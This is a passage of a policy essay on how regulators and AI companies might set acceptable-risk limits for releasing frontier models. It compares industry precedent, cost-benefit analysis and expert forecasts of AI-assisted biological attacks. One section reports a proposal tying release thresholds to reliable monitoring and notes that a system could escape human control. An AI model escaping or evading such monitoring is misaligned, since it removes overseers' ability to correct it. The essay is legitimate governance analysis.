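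The words "single incident" matter as much as the numbers. Ten attacks that each kill 40 people would fall outside California's definition, despite killing 400 people in total. A model that helped fraudsters steal $1,000 each from two million people would probably fall outside it too. Like a limit on societal risk, the definition covers only large events and leaves scattered harm to other laws.

OpenAI now uses both California's harm thresholds and its own. An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under its governance framework but fall below the "severe harm" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The company writes that the two documents serve different purposes and that its other safety measures cover smaller harms. Its version of California's threshold counts only "fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously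 injured a hundred would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's example of it.

### Measuring risk against rivals' models

OpenAI's framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and poorer protection. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

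*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that several companies have adopted provisions like this. GovAI thinks marginal risk is in general a sensible measure, for example when testers compare an attacker who has a model with one who has none. Comparing a model with competitors' models is a more recent practice. Anthropic's policy included a clause of this kind from October 2024. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small if another company had already released something as dangerous.

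The companies argue that strong safeguards achieve little when an attacker can switch to a less protected model. OpenAI's stricter filters would drive away legitimate customers, such as vaccine researchers, without preventing an attack.

This is right if the two models are close substitutes, but they may not be. Suppose ten groups want to attack a power grid and only six can get access to the rival's model. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards to a similar level, it helps the other four. The two models can also have different strengths, so a group could use one to find a weakness and the other to write the code. The condition about overall risk should catch such cases, but OpenAI itself has to estimate the effect, which would be hard for anyone to measure.

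OpenAI's last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only partly does so. Suppose the safeguards of three companies stop 99%, 95% and 70% of dangerous requests. If the first two companies both had OpenAI's condition, each could weaken its safeguards until they stopped just over 70%. Neither could be the first to go lower, but if the third company later fell to 50%, both could follow it down to just above that level.

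The total risk can also rise without any company weakening anything, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next, a danger that Koessler and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and every company regards an increase of up to 10% as too small to matter. If 25 releases each add 10% to the current risk, all of them pass, but the yearly chance grows to about 1 in 92, almost eleven times what it was.

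A fixed baseline prevents this, and OpenAI uses one elsewhere in the same framework. For its High threshold in biology, it compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can't stay below the threshold merely because last year's was already dangerous. OpenAI therefore measures danger against a fixed point but lets the required level of protection depend on what its rivals do. A regulator could let protections depend on rivals while capping the total risk from all models, which no company could enforce on the others.

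### Changes under competitive pressure

Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic now expects to hold back alone only if it has a significant lead. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change to TIME by arguing that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

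This argument has some merit, because if a careful company stops and the others continue, the world may end up with the same dangerous models and one fewer careful developer. But if two companies each promise to pause only when they are well ahead, neither will pause in a close race, when both are under the most pressure to cut corners.

Two policy researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors who fund multibillion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, accepts that the pressure was real but does not believe it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

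The evidence since then is mixed. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a review by the Future of Life Institute, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies. As a group, the companies scored lowest on their plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. Only five answered the institute's survey, so the grades rest mostly on what companies publish, and a company with good private practices could have scored badly.

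Yet companies have also held back at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new models by six weeks, and denied that a safety incident had prompted the decision. Neither company acted because a risk estimate had exceeded a published limit. These pauses suggest that managers will sometimes accept a delay, but outsiders could not have predicted the pauses from the companies' frameworks.

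Counting how many companies have loosened their thresholds is also hard, because the changes differ so much in kind. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, stopped setting a threshold for nuclear weapons, added the clause about rivals and abolished its "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions. The clause about rivals clearly allows more risk in some circumstances, but removing the two levels probably changed nothing. Counting all these changes as moved thresholds would exaggerate the loosening, while counting only changes to the wording of High and Critical would miss Anthropic's change, which concerned what happens after a model crosses a threshold.

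### Proposals for stricter limits

In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations for thresholds of "intolerable" risk, the term that companies had accepted in Seoul. Newman and colleagues, who work at the centre that produced the recommendations, summarise them. Like the companies' frameworks, the recommendations cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. They also cover persuasion, deception, toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption.

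Newman and colleagues recommend setting each threshold with a margin of safety, after deliberation among governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Independent bodies would test models against the thresholds and also help choose them. They cite the precedent of food and medicines, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. Newman and colleagues don't count groups funded almost entirely by leading AI companies as independent.

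Like Russell's later proposals, this approach borrows a procedure, and deliberation would still have to produce the limits. That would be much harder for some of the eight categories than for others, because people can agree on what a death from a biological weapon is but disagree about what counts as discrimination or harmful disruption. A regulator short of time could reasonably start with the categories that involve mass deaths.

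The case for independence has become stronger since June 2025, when they warned that models were approaching the companies' own thresholds and that response plans "need to include saying no". When Astra crossed a threshold the next year, the company that had set it also decided what the crossing meant and which safeguards would be enough. That decision may have been right, but no outside body was responsible for checking it against a limit.

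On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safeguards improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could escape control if people no longer understood what it was doing. They add that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind, and cite the cost of their own pause.

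The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using "perplexity" and other tests to measure how advanced a model is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure means better predictions.

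Like computing power, perplexity is a rough stand-in for danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

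The monitoring requirement is more promising because meeting it takes evidence about a particular safeguard, much as the US Navy requires for submarines. But someone would still have to decide how often monitoring is allowed to fail. Altman and Brockman believe society should choose how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but they did not say how anyone would enforce that choice or what part governments would play.

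## Do the four methods agree on a single case, and how can they be combined?

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that could help someone carry out a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. A regulator must set the maximum acceptable yearly chance of such an attack, counting only attacks that would not happen without the model. The inputs below are illustrative round numbers, but each is close to a figure that people use.

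To use industry precedent, the regulator looks up the yearly chance that other regulators accept of an accident with 1,000 deaths. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, this chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The method takes no arithmetic, but the regulator has to choose which country and industry to follow.

In a cost-benefit analysis, the regulator values each life at $10 million, so the attack would do $10 billion of harm. The release brings a net benefit of $100 million a year before counting the attack. Dividing the benefit by the harm gives a limit of 1 in 100 a year.

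To use revealed preferences, the regulator starts from the 1 in 10,000 yearly risk that Americans run on the roads. The risk of an attack is involuntary, so the regulator makes the limit 1,000 times stricter, based on Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. The limit for each person is then 1 in 10 million a year. Among eight billion people, that allows 800 deaths a year, or four attacks every five years.

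| Method | Calculation | Attacks allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent, strictest | none | 1 in 100 billion |
| Precedent, loosest | none | 1 in 1 million |
| Cost-benefit analysis | $100 million ÷ (1,000 × $10 million) | 1 in 100 |
| Revealed preferences | 8 billion ÷ 10 million ÷ 1,000 | 8 in 10 |
| Expert judgement | experts have rarely named a limit | no figure |

The highest figure is 80 billion times the lowest. No government would knowingly license a product that caused four such attacks every five years, so at least one of these calculations must be wrong.

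### What experts have supplied

Expert judgement has no figure in the table because experts on biological risk have mostly estimated how large the risk is, rather than how much risk is acceptable. The largest such exercise is a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

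The median expert put this chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove almost 90% of the added risk.

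This helps a regulator decide which safeguards to require, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Cost-benefit analysis and industry precedent can give very different answers to that question, even with the same risk estimate. At $10 million a life, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would do $1 trillion of harm. An increase in its annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% would therefore add $12 billion a year in expected harm, and the benefits of all AI models together may well exceed that. But if a regulator extended the loosest precedent in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would be 1 in 100 million a year, and the increase would be more than a million times that limit.

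The estimates also describe a different event from the one in our case. The epidemic they describe is 100 times as deadly, and the forecasts cover the effect of AI in general, not the effect of releasing one model.

### Which differences are mistakes?

The limit based on driving is so loose mainly because so many people are exposed. For a chemical plant with 10,000 neighbours, the same individual risk would allow one accident with 1,000 deaths every million years, which matches the loosest precedent. With eight billion people exposed, it allows 800,000 times as many such accidents.

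Using a limit on individual risk this way is a mistake, because a limit on societal risk is meant to restrict how many people die together.

The thousandfold reduction is a mistake too. Starr measured risk per hour of exposure, and he put motor vehicles in the involuntary group, so by his own classification the risk of driving needs no reduction. Correcting only this mistake would raise the limit to 800 attacks a year, which is even less believable. This suggests that driving can't provide a limit for rare attacks that kill many people.

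Mistakes about units are easier to miss. A precedent may apply to one tunnel or to a whole country's traffic, and neither is obviously comparable to one AI model. If fifty models each just met the cost-benefit limit of 1 in 100 a year, the world could expect an attack every two years. If a regulator had meant that limit to cover the whole world, applying it to each model would be a serious error. A cost-benefit analyst might not object, though, because fifty models would also bring fifty times the benefit.

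### Which differences are about values?

The gap between cost-benefit analysis and precedent remains after these corrections. A cost-benefit analysis would give a threshold of 1 in a million only if the release were worth $10,000 a year, and 1 in 100 billion only if it were worth ten cents a year.

A regulator who copies such a limit without considering the benefits has overlooked something important, but another may believe that benefits to a model's users can't justify the deaths of people who never agreed to the risk. Better data wouldn't refute that moral position. Many cost-benefit analyses assume that a project is acceptable if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. Fischhoff points out that the winners don't have to pay, and that people who often lose may reasonably want compensation each time.

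People also disagree about whether 1,000 deaths in one attack are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. The calculation above treats them as equal. Someone who thinks the attack is ten times as bad would lower the limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. They would have to think it 10,000 times as bad to reach 1 in a million for this reason alone. Aversion to large disasters can therefore explain part of the gap, but few people would defend a weight large enough to explain all of it.

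### How far off are the estimates?

A limit is useful only if someone can compare it with an estimate of the risk, but two tests of expert forecasts about AI and biology found large errors in opposite directions.

In the first, the experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. The abstract of the full 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the team of virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that existing models had already done so.

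In the second, forecasters expected AI to help beginners more than it did. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters predicted about how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

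| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. It also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what newer ones would do.

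The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidental leaks from laboratories, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median for these 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. They may have converged partly because they saw one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who answered independently.

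A more detailed model gives similarly wide ranges. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The estimate is 0.15% today, and about 1% if AI could capably coach people in both laboratory work and planning, with no added safeguards. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to about 13%.

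Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. These figures are close, but this is only partly reassuring because both groups had read a draft containing his reasoning before they answered. Their uncertainty grew with each step from a model's abilities to actual harm, from a factor of about ten for the number of people able to make a virus, to 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for the expected deaths.

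### What a limit can do when the estimate is poor

The limits produced by the methods differ far more than forecasters' estimates of the risk. Even without the figure based on driving, the limits in our case differ by a factor of a billion. Better risk estimates alone would therefore not settle whether to release the model.

A rough estimate is good enough if its whole range is on one side of the limit. Suppose testers think the model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack each year, but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true chance is then between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the model fails a limit of 1 in a million and meets a limit of 1 in 20.

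The decision is difficult when the limit falls inside the range, for example at 1 in 1,000. With a full margin of safety, the regulator would approve the model only if the central estimate were below 1 in 10,000. This rule would also block some models that are safe enough.

The regulator could also ask for better evidence on the most uncertain part of the estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using risk models to find where further tests would help most. If estimates of how many people would attempt an attack differ by a factor of 100, but estimates of the AI model's usefulness to attackers differ by only a factor of three, another laboratory trial of its usefulness may be a poor use of money.

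Finally, exceeding the limit could trigger further scrutiny instead of an automatic ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company might have to carry out deeper tests with outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. This is sensible while estimates are poor, provided somebody other than the release team makes the next decision, so that the team can't approve its own release after a token review.

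None of these rules would let testers verify a very low limit. To show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 100 billion despite a tenfold uncertainty, testers would need a central estimate of 1 in a trillion. They have no evidence that could support such a figure, unless they can show that the model gives attackers no useful help.

### A fixed ceiling with cost-benefit analysis below it

The most promising way to combine the methods is to use them for different purposes. Precedent or a public decision sets a maximum risk that a company may not exceed, whatever the benefits, and cost-benefit analysis determines how much further the company must reduce the risk. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") schemes already work this way.

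Suppose the ceiling for our case is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is Britain's upper limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. The lower limit is 1 in a million. The table compares this scheme with cost-benefit analysis alone.

| Estimated yearly chance | Expected harm per year | Cost-benefit analysis alone | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $200 million | reject | reject |
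| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | release | reject until the risk is ten times lower |
| 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 | release | release with all reasonable safeguards |
| 1 in 2 million | $5,000 | release | release |

In the third row, the company has to consider each further safeguard. Suppose one costs $2 million a year and halves the risk, which saves $250,000. The cost is eight times the gain, so the company would have to buy it under a disproportion factor of 10 but not under a factor of 3.

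The second row shows that if the company can't make the model safer, the ceiling makes society give up $100 million of benefit a year to avoid an average of one death a year. That is ten times the value the regulator put on a life. A regulator who finds this excessive can raise the ceiling, while one who wants to keep it has to argue for giving extra weight to mass attacks or to the victims' lack of consent.

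American regulators have faced legal demands for both halves of this scheme. Fischhoff describes an executive order that required cost-benefit analyses of major federal regulations, and a court ruling on vinyl chloride, a toxic industrial chemical, that barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering cost when setting an acceptable risk. The EPA reviewed the risks society faces and the standards of other institutions, and found no single level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. A ceiling for biological attacks therefore shouldn't automatically apply to every other danger from AI.

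A regulator also has to decide whether a company can offset an increase in one risk by reducing another. Under a principle that risk managers call "globally at least equivalent", a risk can be acceptable if the operator reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. A company might argue that its model's help with vaccines outweighs its help to attackers. But Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often have no rule for adding them up. Until there is such a rule, it seems safer to allow offsets only for reductions the company has already demonstrated, because the benefits of promised vaccines are easy to exaggerate.

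### From the ceiling to a capability threshold

A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is hard to use directly, because no test of an AI model measures the chance of an attack. The regulator needs a risk model to turn the ceiling into a capability threshold. Righetti's model is based on the number of people who have the necessary education and money, and the share of them who could make a virus, could avoid being stopped, and would want to try.

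The example below uses that structure. It covers only attackers who have a science degree and work alone. Its inputs are invented, though some are close to his.

1. **Set the limit.** The release may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.
2. **Estimate what each capable person adds.** Of the people able to make a dangerous virus, 1 in 20 million tries to use one in a given year. One attempt in three escapes detection, and one in five of those kills 1,000 people. Each newly capable person therefore adds a chance of 1 in 300 million.
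3. **Find how many people the limit allows.** The model may make 300 million ÷ 10,000, or 30,000, more people capable.
4. **Turn this into a test result.** If 20 million science graduates have enough money to try, 30,000 is 0.15% of them. The capability threshold is therefore a rise of 0.15 percentage points in the share of graduates who could make the virus.
5. **Add the safeguards.** If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 would-be attackers from getting the model's help, the threshold rises a hundredfold, to 15 percentage points.

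The same steps show what each of the other limits would mean for a company:

| Yearly limit on the attack | Newly capable people allowed | Allowed rise without safeguards | Allowed rise if safeguards stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 million | 15 points | no effective limit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.15 points | 15 points |
| 1 in 1 million | 300 | 0.0015 points | 0.15 points |
| 1 in 100 billion | fewer than one | practically none | practically none |

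A company could not measure a rise of 0.15 points. Even if only 1% of graduates succeeded without AI, a trial would need about 75,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. Active Site's trial had 153 people in total. A trial could detect a rise of 15 points with fewer than a hundred people in each group.

Strong safeguards therefore make the capability threshold testable, but they also have to provide most of the risk reduction. If they stop only 90% of attackers instead of 99%, a model just below the threshold adds ten times the permitted risk, so the company has to test the safeguards at least as carefully as the model. It also needs a margin for errors in the other inputs, especially the number of people who would attempt an attack, which no laboratory can measure.

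The choice of test also matters. In 2025, AI models did as well as a top team of virologists on questions about laboratory problems, but gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. Only a threshold based on the question test would have required safeguards. That test is faster and gives an earlier warning, but the laboratory test is closer to what an attacker would have to do.

A threshold can combine several kinds of evidence. Righetti's main scenario requires both a 10-point rise in laboratory success and attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends building thresholds from several measurable elements, which makes the thresholds more specific. A company that checks each ability separately could miss a dangerous combination, because one ability may matter little until the model acquires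 another.

The example also covers only one route to an attack. Larger groups, governments and people without a degree could use the AI model too, so a regulator would have to divide the 1 in 10,000 among all of them. In Righetti's own model, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because he assumes that newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists. The sevenfold rise already includes his assumption that AI doubles the rate of attempts among everyone except trained biologists. The example holds the rate fixed, so its capability threshold would have to be stricter if AI also encouraged more people to try.

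### Who should make the estimate?

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models and independent experts audit them. Regulators would then compare the results with a predetermined limit when deciding whether to certify an AI model. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limit to policymakers.

This division makes it harder for a company to adjust the estimate to fit the limit, especially if different people estimate each step. In our example, one group could estimate how many people would attempt an attack and another how well the safeguards work. Nobody would then control the final figure, although a company could still influence it by choosing which evidence the groups see.

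The auditors need estimates they can check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that a prediction with a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one with a number. If a company predicts that an AI model will raise novices' success rate by two percentage points and a trial finds an increase of twenty, everyone can see that the risk model needs work.

### Who should set the limit?

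AI companies can act fastest, but a company that sets a strict limit is hurt by the resulting delay, while most of the people it protects are not its customers. Companies have also not used their freedom to set very precise limits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores OpenAI's framework 20% for defining how much risk the company tolerates, partly because its capability thresholds have no explicit link to its definition of severe harm. Companies should still publish limits while no law sets one, because a stated limit is easier to criticise than an unstated one.

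Regulators have a better claim to decide for the public. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Regulators can also protect particular groups. American rules, for example, set stricter limits on the risk that oil and gas facilities pose to schools, hospitals and prisons. The main objections are that regulators may lack expertise, depend on companies for information, or give in to political pressure. Independent auditors would help with the first two problems but not much with the third.

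Citizens could settle some of the value judgements. Experts can't simply report what the public wants, because they meet the public irregularly, lead different lives and disagree with one another about what it wants, as Fischhoff observes. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could spend several days learning about the case and then answer concrete questions, such as how much benefit would justify a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the attack, or whether one attack with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 separate deaths and, if so, by how much.

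Such a panel would be small, and its members might depend heavily on whoever briefed them. It couldn't give consent for everyone else. Its answers would be most useful as a starting point for a regulator, who would have to publicly explain any departure from them. Fischhoff gives analysis a similar role. A technology that fails his test of acceptability can still go ahead if its supporters show why it deserves an exception, and opponents of one that passes have to argue for a stricter standard. He warns that offering analysis in place of a fair political process will make conflicts worse.

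Even a legitimate national decision leaves out most of the people at risk. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. If the victims of our attack were spread evenly around the world, an American regulator who counted only American deaths would count about 40 of the 1,000. The harm counted would fall from $10 billion to about $400 million. If all the benefits went to Americans, the cost-benefit limit would rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4.

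An international agreement could correct this by making every country count all the deaths. It could also set a ceiling on the total risk and divide it among countries, since attackers can use a model from wherever the rules are loosest. But governments already disagree by a factor of 100,000 about accidents with 1,000 deaths, and negotiating one number could take longer than building several generations of models. Governments might agree sooner on a loose common ceiling that each country may tighten, and on a shared method of estimating risk. A loose ceiling would still be worth having if it stopped the most dangerous releases, but the countries where companies build the most capable models would have to take part.
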